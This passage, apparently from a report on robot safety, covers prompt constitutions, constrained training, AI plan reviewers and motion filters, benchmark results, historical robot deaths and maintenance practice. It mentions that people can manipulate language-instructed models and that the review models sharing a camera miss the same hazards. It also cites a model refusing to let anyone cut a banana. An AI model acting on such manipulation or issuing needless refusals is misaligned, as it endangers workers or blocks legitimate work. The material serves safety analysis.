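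Sermanet and colleagues tried to write better rules by having models generate them from pictures of undesirable situations, then amend each rule by inventing cases where it failed. They compared 339 constitutions, or sets of rules, on the ASIMOV benchmark, which asks whether an instruction is undesirable in a given scene. The table shows how often the model agreed with people. For the last column, the researchers prompted the model to treat good as bad, to test how much its judgment depends on the written rules.

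| Rules in the prompt | Ordinary prompt | Good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The headline result of 84.3% is the average of the two figures in the bottom row. With an ordinary prompt, the best constitution was only about four points better than no rules and less than three points better than Asimov's laws. The comparison with no rules is loose, because the researchers asked a vaguer question in that case. The researchers want people to review a constitution before using it, but that would be hard with the best one, which is about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. A factory would probably do better with a short list of rules specific to the cell, and can expect them to reduce bad plans but not eliminate them.

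### Training with a limit on expected harm

Developers can also try to build caution into the weights. In constrained training, the robot learns by trial and error, earning a reward for finishing the job and running up a cost whenever it does something unsafe. The aim is to

maximise the expected reward R, subject to expected cost C ≤ b

where b is the permitted cost. A common way to solve this is to maximise R − λ(C − b). The training program raises the price λ while the cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under, so the penalty adjusts itself, unlike the fixed penalty in a production planner.

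*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) describes SafeVLA, a 2025 method, as one of the first to apply constrained training to these models. Its developers trained it in Safety-CHORES, a simulated environment built for the purpose. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a test set of 532 simulated episodes of picking up, finding and fetching objects.

A budget for expected harm limits only the average, so it can permit severe injuries. Suppose a crushed hand counts as 1 and the budget is 0.01 per job. A policy that crushes a hand once in every 100 jobs meets the budget exactly, but at 240 jobs a shift it would crush two or three hands per shift. Reducing the budget to zero only partly solves this, because training covers a limited number of jobs. A policy with no injuries in 1,000 simulated jobs could still have a true rate of about 3 per 1,000, or roughly two injuries every three shifts.

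*ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a second network to estimate, from the camera image, whether the robot can still avoid a violation. Training rewards the robot for doing its task while it is well inside the safe region, and only for recovering when it is near the edge. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, this reduced the safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the task success rate by 13 percentage points. Some of SafeVLA's remaining violations were therefore avoidable without reducing task success. But ShieldVLA still commits violations, and because it learns what is unsafe from another model's scores, it can also learn that model's mistakes.

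Total cost is also a poor measure of injury. If an arm exceeds a 140 N limit by 5 N for ten seconds, the excess adds up to 50 newton-seconds. If it exceeds the limit by 300 N for a tenth of a second, the total is only 30 newton-seconds, but the contact is far more likely to injure somebody. *SafeVLA-Bench* therefore reports how far the worst violation exceeds the limit. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* also counts "safe success", which requires the robot to finish the job without any violations and is closer to what a factory needs.

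The robot learns from safety violations, so training it around real people could injure them. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains the policy on predicted video, using a model that estimates what the camera would show after each movement and how likely a collision is. This protects people during training, but the accuracy of the predictions limits how safe the policy can be.

### A second model that reviews the plan

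A reviewing model receives the rules, the proposed task and a description or picture of the scene. It accepts the task or rejects it with a reason before the robot moves. Sermanet and colleagues propose putting such a model in a separate, protected "safety brain" between the main model and the robot's controls, though they haven't built one.

AutoRT had a simpler version, in which a language model reviewed the proposed tasks under a different prompt. In a sample from 64 ordinary scenes, people judged 31 of 259 proposed tasks unsuitable. The model rejected 17 of those 31, along with 28 acceptable tasks. Human operators, who could take over the robots remotely, rejected the other 14. Each operator supervised three to five robots, so this safeguard depends on their attention.

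The five difficult scenes show the limits of a second check. When the researchers prompted the first model to propose unsafe tasks, the reviewer rejected 34 of 36. When the first model had the constitution, it proposed only 15 unsuitable tasks, but the reviewer approved five of them. At its earlier error rate, it would have missed about one. The numbers are small, but the reviewer probably tends to miss the same hazards as the first model because the two models are similar. This would be a common-cause failure, as discussed earlier. A reviewer with its own camera, or with access to the maintenance schedule, would help more than a second copy of the same model.

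Sermanet and colleagues also tested a reviewer on seven dangerous driving commands, such as one to ignore a stop sign. With the best prompts, it caught all seven. With so few tests, the true miss rate could still be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence.

### A conventional filter underneath

The last point where a rule can be applied is between the model's output and the motors. *VLSA* (2025) adds a layer of explicit physical constraints there, without retraining the vision-language-action (VLA) model. The paper argues that with training alone, safety still depends on the model's probabilistic outputs.

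Like any other safety filter, such a layer receives only the commanded movement, so it works the same way whether a program or a network produced that movement. Liu and colleagues' electrical-switching trials, in which a filter made simulated attempts safer, are useful evidence here even though a person was steering the robot. The safety controller can sit below the filter as before. People can also deliberately manipulate models that take plain-language instructions, which is another reason to have a layer underneath that accepts no language.

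A filter can disrupt the model above it. If the filter keeps diverting the arm around a worker, the camera will show positions that never occurred in the demonstrations, and the model may keep steering the arm towards the same spot. The filter will still enforce its limits, but the job may stall until somebody reaches in to help. The filter will also let the robot set down the solvent beside the heater, because that movement is slow, gentle and far from anyone.

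### What the benchmarks measure

A high safety score can refer to quite different things, and most of the published scores come from tests in which no robot moves.

| Test | What the model does | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRT's task tests (2024) | Proposes tasks, which people judge safe or unsuitable | Plans for real scenes |
| ASIMOV (2025) | Judges whether an instruction is undesirable | Answers about scenes |
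| ASIMOV-2.0 (2025) | Answers questions about text and video, and points at objects in pictures | Answers about scenes |
| Safety-CHORES (2025) | Moves a robot in a simulator | Simulated behaviour |
| ASIMOV-Agentic (2026) | Decides whether to call for a movement, refuse it or ask a person | Decisions by a planning model |

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, which contains 319 written scenarios based on hospital injury reports, 287 computer-generated videos and 164 pictures. The leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. On video, which is much closer than text to what a factory robot has to work from, GPT-5 scored 40 points lower than on text and Claude Opus 4.1 27 points lower.

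The pictures tested whether a model applies a robot's physical limits. In one example, the prompt gives the robot's maximum load as 20 kg, and the model must point to the items the robot can lift. The models broke such limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The best models broke limits on the gripper's shape and type more often than any other kind.

The researchers also asked for the last moment in each video when somebody could still have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by an average of 0.75 s. In that time the gearbox arm, moving at 0.31 m/s, travels 23 cm.

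Newer models do much better. In the DeepMind results that Utomo reproduces, ER 2 scored 97.9% for following safety instructions and Claude Opus 5 scored 95.9%. DeepMind's previous ER model, ER 1.6, released in April 2026, scored only 47.2%. Because scores can differ this much between versions, a factory has to repeat its own tests whenever the supplier replaces a model.

ASIMOV-Agentic comes closest to testing what a plan reviewer does. According to Parada, it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe requests to move, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for help when it is uncertain. Utomo notes that the launch announcement gives no scores for it. *ARC* (2026) argues that the benchmark tests a model's behaviour but doesn't certify a whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The paper promotes its own scheme to fill that gap, but the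 criticism is fair, because a benchmark can't show whether the camera in the gearbox cell has a view behind the housing.

### A jam with a hand in the machine

Suppose the cell's gear feeder jams. A technician opens a panel at the back and reaches in. A colleague at the front, who can't see the technician, tells the robot to clear the jam.

If the camera shows the hand, a written rule may well work. Sermanet and colleagues tried something similar over a video call, telling the model to use the tool on the left on whatever was on the board. The model gave a violation score of 0% for a knife and a banana and 92% for a knife and a hand, and in the second case it proposed removing the hand from the board. In another trial it refused to let anyone cut a banana because the fruit was fragile, so a worker with a jammed feeder might also get baffling refusals.

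If the feeder hides the technician's hand from the camera, the rule won't trigger, and a reviewer that uses only the same camera will miss the hand too. A reviewer that also receives the panel's status and the service log could reject the task without seeing the hand, provided the technician signed in.

The motion filter has a different weakness. It can limit how hard the arm presses on the technician's hand, but the hand can be injured without the arm touching it. If the arm pulls a stuck gear free, the feeder's spring-loaded slide can jump forward and crush the hand.

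| Layer | Hand in the camera's view | Hand hidden by the feeder |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | Probably catches it | Misses it |
| Constrained training | May catch it, if training included similar scenes | Misses it |
| Plan review | Probably catches it | Catches it only with other information, such as the service log |
| Motion filter | Limits contact with the arm, but not with the slide | Limits the arm only if it treats unseen space as occupied |
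| Safety controller with a switch on the panel | Stops the arm and the feeder | Stops the arm and the feeder |

The switch works by detecting the open panel, so it doesn't need to detect the hand. It protects the technician only if the integrator has connected it to the feeder as well as the arm, and if there is no other opening to reach through. Cutting the power doesn't release a compressed spring, so the feeder also needs a mechanical catch to hold the slide. The switch can't prevent harm from the solvent, so prevention there depends on the written rules, the training and the reviewer.

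### Whether AI may carry a safety function

Engineers disagree about whether a learned model may carry a safety function itself or should only work above a conventional one.

A light curtain detects when something breaks its beams, but it can't distinguish a person from a pallet and may not detect someone who has already walked through. A camera with a model that detects people may be able to show where they are, whether they are crouching behind a housing and which way their hands are moving. With that information, the robot can keep working where a light curtain would stop it. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, Samuel Reeves of Fort Robotics, which makes safety controllers, said that humanoids need data on a person's location and pose that is reliable enough for safety decisions. Amit Goel of Nvidia said that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information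 often, and described a system that stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and lets it continue when they are safe.

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), by Michael Bearman, takes the opposite position in its title. Much of the case for it follows from how engineers calculate performance levels. As with a humanoid's balancing software, the problem is the lack of a dependable failure rate. A people detector's errors depend on the lighting and on the clothing and posture of whoever is there, and they can change with every update. The Wall Street Journal report contrasts conventional "deterministic" robots with "probabilistic" ones run by AI, but probability itself isn't the objection, since contactors also fail at random. The constant exchange that Goel wants also gives a fault in the production software more ways to affect the safety software.

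According to Utomo, DeepMind's ER 2 scored 93.0% on a test of detecting people within 1 m. If all of its errors were missed people and a worker approached the gearbox arm 240 times a shift, the model would miss about 17 of those approaches. Utomo also reports that the model's streaming service accepts only one picture a second. A person walks 1.6 m in that time and could reach the robot between pictures.

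Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including anything where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says an earlier feature that stops the robot when a person enters its area is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". These warnings are hard to reconcile with Parada's description of stopping near people as a key requirement of collaborative safety standards. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model halts a humanoid when someone is near and resumes by itself once the area is clear. The hazard analysis of the gearbox cell identified restarting without a person's confirmation as a dangerous command.

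If the AI can cancel a stop, it is performing a safety function. If it can only add stops, the light curtain still protects anyone the AI misses as well as it did before, though extra stops cause their own problems, such as workers reaching in to free an arm that keeps freezing. An AI that can overrule the curtain when it classifies a shape as a trolley could leave a person unprotected. Even if it mistook only one person in 1,000 for a trolley, this would happen about once every four shifts, at 240 entries a shift.

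This favours keeping AI above the conventional function for now. A learned detector could still qualify in future. One that only locates people, has a measured failure rate and is paired with a second sensor of a different kind has a much better chance than a general model that also plans the work. Thumm and colleagues calculated a failure rate for such a camera system but didn't consider the result sufficient for PL d.

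The pressure to rely on AI will be greatest for walking humanoids. An integrator can't protect people with a light curtain at a single doorway if the robot moves around the building, and a scanner at floor level can't detect a hand reaching towards the robot's gripper.

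## Maintenance, repair and the building of robots by robots

During production, a gate, a scanner and a light beam protect people from the moving arm in the gearbox cell. Once a week the technician opens the gate, walks through the scanner field and puts a hand on the machinery. Cutting the power would keep the arm still, but a technician tracing a grinding noise has to turn the joint to hear it. Repairs also tend to start after the robot has done something unexpected, so the technician cannot rely on the task program to predict what it will do next.

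More than half of the US robot deaths that Layne found involved maintenance. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) analysed Japanese accidents and found that the most common cause was people entering a robot's working area to maintain or inspect it.

### Two deaths in the 1980s

Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died in July 1981 at a Japanese factory that made transport machinery. He was servicing faulty equipment beside a robot when its arm pressed into his back and ruptured his internal organs, according to Fujimori's (藤森) report on robot regulation for Japan's health ministry, *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*.

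*Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982) describes what is probably the same accident without naming the victim. The worker found a fault in a shaving machine that ran in step with a robot. He switched off the link between the two machines, adjusted the shaving machine by hand and switched the link back on. The robot's arm, which had been waiting behind him, extended fully and pinned him against the machine.

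Later accounts differ on some details. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, writes that Urada was repairing the arm itself and started it by accident. Posch also writes that Urada had climbed over a fence that would have cut the power if he had opened it, and that his colleagues didn't know how to switch the robot off.

The other death was at a die-casting company in Michigan in July 1984. A robot there took castings out of a machine, dipped them in a tank and put them in a press, in a cycle of about a minute. *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, by NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute, says that a 34-year-old operator entered the robot's working area while it was running, perhaps to clear scrap metal with an air hose. The back of the robot swung round and pinned him against a steel post. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. A colleague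 at the next machine heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look.

The rescuers struggled to move the robot with its teach pendant, the handheld control for programming it. They freed the man only after fetching a pendant from another robot, and he died five days later. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* called this the first documented robot death in the United States, although a robot had killed Robert Williams at Ford five years earlier.

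The table shows my best reading of the evidence on which limits would have helped.

| Measure | Urada | Die-casting operator |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of at most 250 mm/s | Little help, because the arm came from behind | Little help, because lasting pressure did the harm |
| Gate that cuts the power | No help if he climbed the fence | No help, because he could walk round it |
| Start button outside the fence | Probably | No, because the robot was already running |
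| Stop on contact | Only if the force stayed low | No, because the robot had already stalled |
| Low force limit and automatic reversal | Probably | Probably |

Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that even a slow arm can trap somebody who doesn't see it coming. An arm half a metre behind a person and moving at 250 mm/s takes two seconds to reach them, but they have no reason to turn round.

Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, suggest software that reverses the die-casting robot's movement when the robot meets an obstruction. One American manufacturer already had such a system. Reversal needs its own check, because an arm backing away from one person could hit another.

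The investigators wrote that the operator's behaviour may have been the main factor. He had finished a week of robot training three weeks earlier, and colleagues had warned him about going inside. But the safety rail had gaps of 81 and 48 cm beside its interlocked gate. The company had added the steel post to restrict the arm if it went out of control, and neither the operator nor the managers had noticed that the robot could crush someone against the post. It seems unfair to blame the operator for a hazard that the managers also missed.

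Japan had no rules specifically for robots when Urada died. In 1983 the government added requirements on programming, guarding, inspecting and repairing them. Employers now have to stop a robot before anyone cleans, oils, repairs or adjusts it, unless the work can only be done with the robot running, in which case they must take separate precautions.

### A stationary robot may be about to start

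A robot arm waiting for a signal looks the same as one that is switched off. In another Japanese case, a worker saw a faulty part on a conveyor beside a stationary loading robot. He climbed up and lifted the part out, which probably triggered a limit switch. The robot started and pressed him down from behind.

OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors, describes a similar accident in which a worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor. Dirt had been blocking the beam, so once it was gone, the sensor sent its normal signal and the robot resumed its program, striking the worker. Every part of the system worked properly, but a hazard analysis could have caught the danger by treating "clean the sensor" as a possible start command.

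A robot may still have power when it shows a red light or an error message. Kawaguchi and colleagues found that makers used different methods for the same kind of stop. Some cut all the power, some cut only the motors' supply, and some kept the motors powered to hold the arm in place. While the motors have power, a control fault can move the arm.

### Locking off the power

For a repair that needs no movement, the technician should isolate every source of energy and lock it off. In the gearbox cell, this involves five steps:

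1. Tell the people nearby, and stop the arm in a position where nothing can fall.
2. Switch off the electricity and shut the compressed-air valve.
3. Fit a personal padlock to each isolator and keep the key.
4. Release or block stored energy, such as air in the hoses, a compressed spring or the weight of the raised arm.
5. Try to start the robot, to check that it can't move.

The padlock protects the technician from colleagues as well as from the software. In one of OSHA's examples, a worker accidentally tripped the power switch while a colleague was servicing a robot, and the arm hit the colleague's hand. Fujimori reports that people often violate Japan's general rule on stopping machines, either by never stopping the machine or by stopping it without doing anything to prevent somebody else from starting it.

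If two technicians are inside, each needs their own padlock. With one shared lock, the first to finish could restore the power while the other was still working.

Stored energy is easy to overlook because it remains after the power is off. One car factory in the survey by Kawaguchi and colleagues had a hydraulic robot whose arm shot upwards after somebody switched off its pump. If a technician removes the motor that carries an electric arm's shoulder brake, the arm drops unless something is holding it up.

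### Moving the arm with somebody beside it

When the technician needs the arm to move, the robot has to be in manual mode. OSHA gives a maximum speed of 250 mm/s for any part of the robot. The safety controller should enforce this limit, because the fault the technician is looking for may be in the motion controller.

The technician also holds an enabling device, usually a three-position switch on the teach pendant. The arm can move only while the switch is held in the middle position. It stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either. Anybody else inside the fence should have one too.

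In manual mode, the pendant must be the only control that can move the arm. The robot must ignore the production planner, the task program's automatic start and any remote connection. Otherwise, a service engineer in another city could move a joint while looking at a camera image that doesn't show the technician.

The arm can hurt someone even at slow speed. Suppose it moves the wrong way and the technician takes half a second to let go of the switch. The controller needs another 0.15 s to react, and the arm brakes at 2.5 m/s². It travels about 17.5 cm before it stops, so it will hit someone working 10 cm away.

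A heavier arm also presses harder at the same speed. By the earlier contact formula, the gearbox arm would press a trapped hand with about 230 N at 250 mm/s, which is below the limit for brief contact but well above the 140 N limit for lasting pressure. An arm with an effective mass of 200 kg would reach about 970 N at that speed. Technicians therefore need to stand where the arm can't pin them, and should move a large robot much more slowly than the permitted maximum.

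Fatigue makes mistakes with the pendant more likely. Kawaguchi and colleagues cite Swedish advice to limit continuous programming with a pendant to an hour.

Restarting should take several deliberate actions. The technicians leave with their tools, remove their padlocks and close the gate. One of them checks the whole cell and presses the reset button outside the fence. The reset only makes the robot ready, and a separate command starts production, preferably with a first cycle at reduced speed.

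### Why people bypass safeguards

Surveys from the 1970s and 1980s suggest that few robot injuries began with somebody breaking the rules. The CDC cites two surveys in which unauthorised entry accounted for 11.2% of injuries in Japan and 5.1% in Sweden. Programming and repair accounted for the largest share in both.

The Japanese percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 11.2% may represent two incidents in which nobody was hurt. Kawaguchi and colleagues give the same figure for careless approaches among 18 near misses, and Sugimoto also wrote the survey that the CDC cites. Twelve of the 18 near misses happened during programming, testing, manual operation or repair.

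These surveys also don't show how often people get away with bypassing a safeguard. Germany's accident insurers estimated in 2006 that workers had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or temporarily. Most of these machines were not robots, but the technicians and the pressures are similar. If a similar share of robot cells had a disabled gate switch, the switch's calculated failure rate would be little use for estimating the risk to people.

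People usually bypass a safeguard because it gets in the way of the job. They may need to see a tool up close while it runs, or to clear the same jam for the fifth time that day. OSHA lists pressure to resume production among the sources of accidents, and says that the most common human error is becoming so familiar with the robot that people put themselves in danger. Both are understandable. A worker who has reached in 500 times without injury has good evidence that reaching in is usually safe, but very little evidence about whether it causes an accident once in 10,000 times.

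Designers can reduce the incentive to bypass safeguards. In the earlier planning example, reaching in cleared each jam in a minute and saved 15 minutes over the five jams in a shift. If the arm could stop in a position that let production resume immediately, and the proper method took only a minute and a half, the shortcut would save two and a half minutes a shift.

Removing the reason to enter the cell is even better. The integrator can put the sensor's reflector where a worker can clean it from outside the fence, or fit a window and a lamp so that nobody has to open the gate to see a problem. If technicians regularly need to watch the screwdriver turning, the cell should have a slow mode for that task, because otherwise somebody will tape down the gate switch and watch it at full speed.

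A coded switch, which responds only to the matching part on its own gate, is harder to defeat than one that any magnet can operate. The controller can also check for tampering. If the maintenance log shows a service every Tuesday but the gate switch hasn't registered an opening for a month, somebody has probably disabled the switch. Before ordering one that is harder to defeat, the manager should ask what the technician was trying to do.

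### When one robot repairs another machine

Suppose a mobile robot arm has to replace a worn roller on a conveyor. If the conveyor starts while the arm is holding the roller, it could drag the arm sideways or throw the roller at somebody. Both machines therefore have to confirm that the conveyor is isolated.

The conveyor's safety controller should report that it has cut the power, that both contactors have opened and that the belt isn't moving. A message saying "stop command sent" isn't enough. The repair robot then sends a start command, just as a technician tries the switch after locking it off, and the conveyor should not start. The robot must also check that it is at the machine that was locked off, for example by having the conveyor flash a coded light before the job starts.

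Once these checks have passed, the conveyor's safety controller gives the robot permission to work and keeps the conveyor stopped until the robot returns that permission. The controller and the robot exchange regular messages. If the messages stop, the robot leaves the job as safely as it can, but the conveyor stays isolated. Otherwise, a lost radio signal could restart the conveyor before the robot had finished.

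A software lock of this kind may be enough to protect the repair robot, but a technician who comes to help needs a physical lock on the conveyor's power and a way to stop the robot. If the repair robot finishes first and returns its permission, the technician's lock must still keep the conveyor off. OSHA warns that where the working areas of two robots overlap, one robot can hit a worker who is repairing the other.

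### Stopping halfway through a repair

A supervisor may withdraw the robot's permission in the middle of the job, for example because another team needs the area or the robot has the wrong work order. Nothing has failed, and there may be no danger to anyone yet, but an immediate stop could leave a 15 kg roller hanging from one bolt.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers decide in advance how the robot should end each action. Some machines already have suitable procedures, such as moving a valve to a set position when the power fails, but engineers need to check that these cover every stage of the job. The exits for the conveyor repair might look like this.

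| Stage of the repair | What the robot does if it loses permission |
|---|---|
| Both bolts are tight | Moves away |
| One bolt is out, but the frame supports the roller | Moves away and reports the missing bolt |
| The roller is in the gripper | Lowers the roller into a cradle, then moves away |
| The new roller is in place, but the bolts are loose | Tightens both bolts, or holds the roller and calls a technician |

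A protective stop must take priority over this table. If somebody is under the roller, the robot must hold the roller still, because lowering it into the cradle could crush them. If people want to enter while the robot is completing its exit, the gate should stay locked until the robot has finished. Anybody already inside must still be able to get out.

Gill-Lakhowal suggests withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. Random tests can miss a short but dangerous stage. If a ten-minute repair includes six seconds in which the robot carries the roller over the frame, a random test has a 1% chance of falling in that interval. Engineers would need about 300 tests for a 95% chance of testing it at least once. They should therefore test each stage deliberately and use random tests to look for stages they have forgotten.

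They also need to measure how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors. If it takes half a second, an arm moving at 0.2 m/s travels another 10 cm, which may be enough to pull the roller out of its support.

### Keeping the safety settings intact

After a repair, a robot may work perfectly even though its safety limits are no longer right for it. For example, a technician might replace the controller and load a two-year-old backup made before the integrator enlarged the scanner field. The arm would still make good gearboxes, but the scanner would use the old, smaller field.

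A checksum helps detect changes to a robot's safety settings. The controller calculates a short number from all the settings, and changing a speed limit from 0.31 to 3.1 m/s almost certainly changes that number. With a 32-bit checksum, the chance that a random change leaves it the same is about one in 4.3 billion. OSHA recommends comparing checksums as a quick check for changes since the last inspection. The technician has to compare the number with the current approved record, because an old backup still matches the checksum recorded for the old settings.

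A matching checksum shows only that the settings haven't changed. If the integrator mistakenly entered 3.1 m/s at the start and approved it, the checksum will still match. It also can't detect changes outside the controller, such as worn brakes or a scanner that a forklift has turned away from the bench.

Replacing a part can make the robot's position measurements inaccurate. Suppose a technician fits a new position sensor in the shoulder and sets its zero point two degrees off. At a reach of 1.5 m, the gripper is then about 5 cm from where the controller calculates it to be. When the controller calculates that the arm has stopped at the edge of its permitted area, the arm may be 5 cm past it. The technician should move the arm to a fixed mark in the cell and check its position before production resumes.

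Software updates need similar care. For example, the maker may change the braking so that it shakes the arm less, which makes the robot take longer to stop. The settings and their checksum stay the same, so only a new stopping test would reveal the problem. The maker should tell the factory which updates affect movement, and the factory should repeat the test after each one.

Digital signatures help show that the software is genuine. The maker signs the software with a secret key, and the robot uses the matching public key to check that it came from the maker and that nobody has altered it since. An ordinary checksum can't do this, because anyone who changes the software can calculate a new checksum. The robot should also refuse older versions with known faults, since these carry valid signatures too. But a signature doesn't show that the software is suitable for a particular cell.

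Each technician should have a personal login, because the change log can't show who made a change if technicians share a password. The login should permit only the changes the job requires. For example, someone who replaces grippers may need to enter the new gripper's weight but not to enlarge the arm's permitted area. When someone changes a safety setting, a different person should compare the new value with the risk assessment before the robot restarts.

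### A new gripper makes the old distance unsafe

Suppose the gripper in the gearbox cell breaks and the factory replaces it with a stronger model that weighs 4 kg more. The technician regards this as a repair. The new gripper uses the same bolts and picks up the same housings, so nobody reopens the risk assessment.

The original arm had an effective mass of 11 kg with its load, moved at 1 m/s and braked at 2.5 m/s². The new gripper raises the effective mass to 15 kg. If the brakes provide the same force, the arm slows at only 1.83 m/s². The reaction time is still 0.15 s, and the person still approaches at 1.6 m/s.

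| | Old gripper | New gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to standstill | 0.55 s | 0.70 s |
| Braking distance | 0.20 m | 0.27 m |
| Required separation at 1 m/s | 1.48 m | 1.79 m |
| Highest speed if a hand could be trapped | 0.31 m/s | 0.26 m/s |

The braking distance grows by 7 cm, but the separation distance grows by 31 cm because the person keeps walking during the extra braking time. If the factory keeps the old setting of 1.48 m, the 25 cm allowance for errors disappears and the person could reach the arm just before it stops.

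The checksum stays the same throughout, because nobody has changed the safety settings. As with the slow scanner, the workers notice nothing, but a stopping test would give 0.70 s instead of 0.55 s.

The factory can increase the distance to 1.79 m, or keep the old distance and limit the arm to about 0.80 m/s. It also has to lower the contact speed near the bench and repeat the force measurements. These calculations assume a constant braking force, which real arms don't provide in every position, so the technician should also measure the new stopping time. OSHA recommends checking stopping performance and safety distances periodically, but the check after a gripper change shouldn't wait for the next scheduled one.

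Some robots detect contact from their motor currents. If nobody enters the gripper's new weight on such a robot, the software may register the extra 4 kg, a force of about 39 N, as a person pushing on the arm, or miss part of a real push in the opposite direction. Frequent false stops after a tool change are a sign of this, and raising the contact threshold to prevent them would make the arm more dangerous.

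### Changes that nobody authorised

An attacker can make an unauthorised change, but so can a technician who borrows a password to make the arm faster. Either can leave a limit too high or a sensor switched off, which puts the worker at the bench in the same danger.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers cybersecurity where it affects people's safety. Makers and integrators have to consider how somebody could interfere with the robot and how that could injure people, then protect the relevant parts. For the gearbox cell, the assessment would cover the network, remote maintenance, memory sticks, service laptops and the update system. It should also cover people with legitimate access, such as a contractor whose account still works a year after the job ended.

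A sensible rule is that only someone at the cell can change the safety settings. The controller can require a physical key and a stopped arm before it accepts new values. An engineer elsewhere can still read the fault log and suggest a change, but the technician at the cell has to install and test it. This causes delays when the nearest qualified technician is several hours away. Allowing remote changes would avoid those delays but require more trust in the network.

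A factory should fix a known security weakness quickly, but any change to safety software calls for new tests. Keeping the safety controller small and separate from the production network lets the factory update its ordinary computers without changing the function that stops the robot.

### Robots that build robots

A factory can truthfully advertise that robots build its robots if a single arm drives a few screws. A production line that runs itself is very different, because machines also bring the parts, clear jams, repair each other and decide when a robot is ready to sell.

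Company announcements often blur the difference between robots working in a factory and robots building robots without people. Figure, a Californian humanoid maker, announced a factory called BotQ in March 2025 and said that its humanoids would help to build others there. This was a plan for robots to work on the line, which doesn't mean that the line would have no people. Foxconn's plans for humanoids in Houston concerned a factory for Nvidia's servers, and the Chinese company UBTech has mostly promoted its humanoids for work in car and electronics factories, where they would help to make products other than robots. None of these announcements is good evidence that a factory in 2026 can make humanoids without human workers.

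A fully automated line is hard to achieve because small failure rates add up. Suppose assembling a robot takes 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time. Only about 37% of the robots would be assembled without a problem. At 99.99% per step, about one robot in ten would still need intervention. People open guards and reach into machines during these interventions, so a more automated factory may put fewer people at risk but give the remaining technicians more dangerous work.

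To judge a company's claim, it would help to know how many hours the line runs without anyone entering, and how many times people have to step in for each finished robot. A video of one humanoid tightening a screw on another doesn't show either number.

### Testing each new robot separately

Suppose an assembly robot fits a brake to another robot's shoulder. The screws need a torque of 10 Nm, but somebody has entered 1.0 Nm in the factory's database. The assembly robot tightens each screw to 1.0 Nm, measures the torque accurately and records a pass, because it checks the measurement against the wrong value.

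Repeating the check with the same software would give the same result, because both runs would contain the same mistake, as two copies of a balancing program would. If the line builds 40 robots a day and nobody notices the mistake for ten days, 400 robots leave the factory with loose brakes.

A release test has to check whether the brake holds. The tester stretches out the finished arm, adds the heaviest permitted load, cuts the power and measures whether the arm drops. The required result should come from the approved design, without passing through the assembly line's database. The test equipment also needs its own sensors, which technicians calibrate with known weights. If the tester had the same faulty force sensor as the robots it was testing, both could give the same wrong reading.

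Every robot needs this test, because testing only a sample can miss a single cracked brake or badly fitted cable. The test should also cover the stopping time, the force limits and the zero position of each joint, and compare the installed software and safety settings with the approved versions. The software that assembled the robot should not have permission to change the results or release a robot that has failed.

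The factory also has to record which machine, software version and batch of parts went into each robot. If a shoulder brake fails two years later and the arm falls, the maker can then find the other robots with the same fault and tell their owners to stop using them. Without those records, the maker might have to recall every robot it has sold or wait for another brake to fail.

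## Testing, proof and legal approval

Every robot that leaves a production line needs its own release test, but passing it shows only that the brake held on the day of the test. The people who approve the gearbox cell must judge whether its safety functions will still work after years of use, in situations nobody has tried. They can use tests, failure data for the parts, simulation and mathematical proof, but none of these covers everything they must judge.

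### Why testing alone takes centuries

A safety function at PL d may have at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Suppose the factory tries to show this just by running the function and waiting for it to fail. If failures come at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing without a failure. This requires λT to be about 3, so the test must run for about 3 million hours. One robot running day and night would need 342 years. A fleet of 750 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, could finish in one year. Testing for PL e would take ten times as long.

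Even a system with a true failure rate one-tenth of the maximum allowed would have about a one-in-four chance of not passing, because of a failure during the 3 million hours.

If the software fails during a test, the most cautious response is to restart the test from zero. Littlewood and Wright explain that safety-critical projects commonly have to remove every known fault, so the test counts only if it runs from start to finish without a failure. If the software stayed the same, one failure would raise the required test time from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million. But a repair changes the software, so the hours already completed tested only the old version.

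Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that this reliability cannot feasibly be quantified, whether the software is ordinary or fault-tolerant. Fault-tolerant designs often run several separately written programs, on the assumption that they fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million uses. But if a tenth of each program's failures come from a shared misunderstanding of the task, they will fail together once in 10,000. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing but also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.

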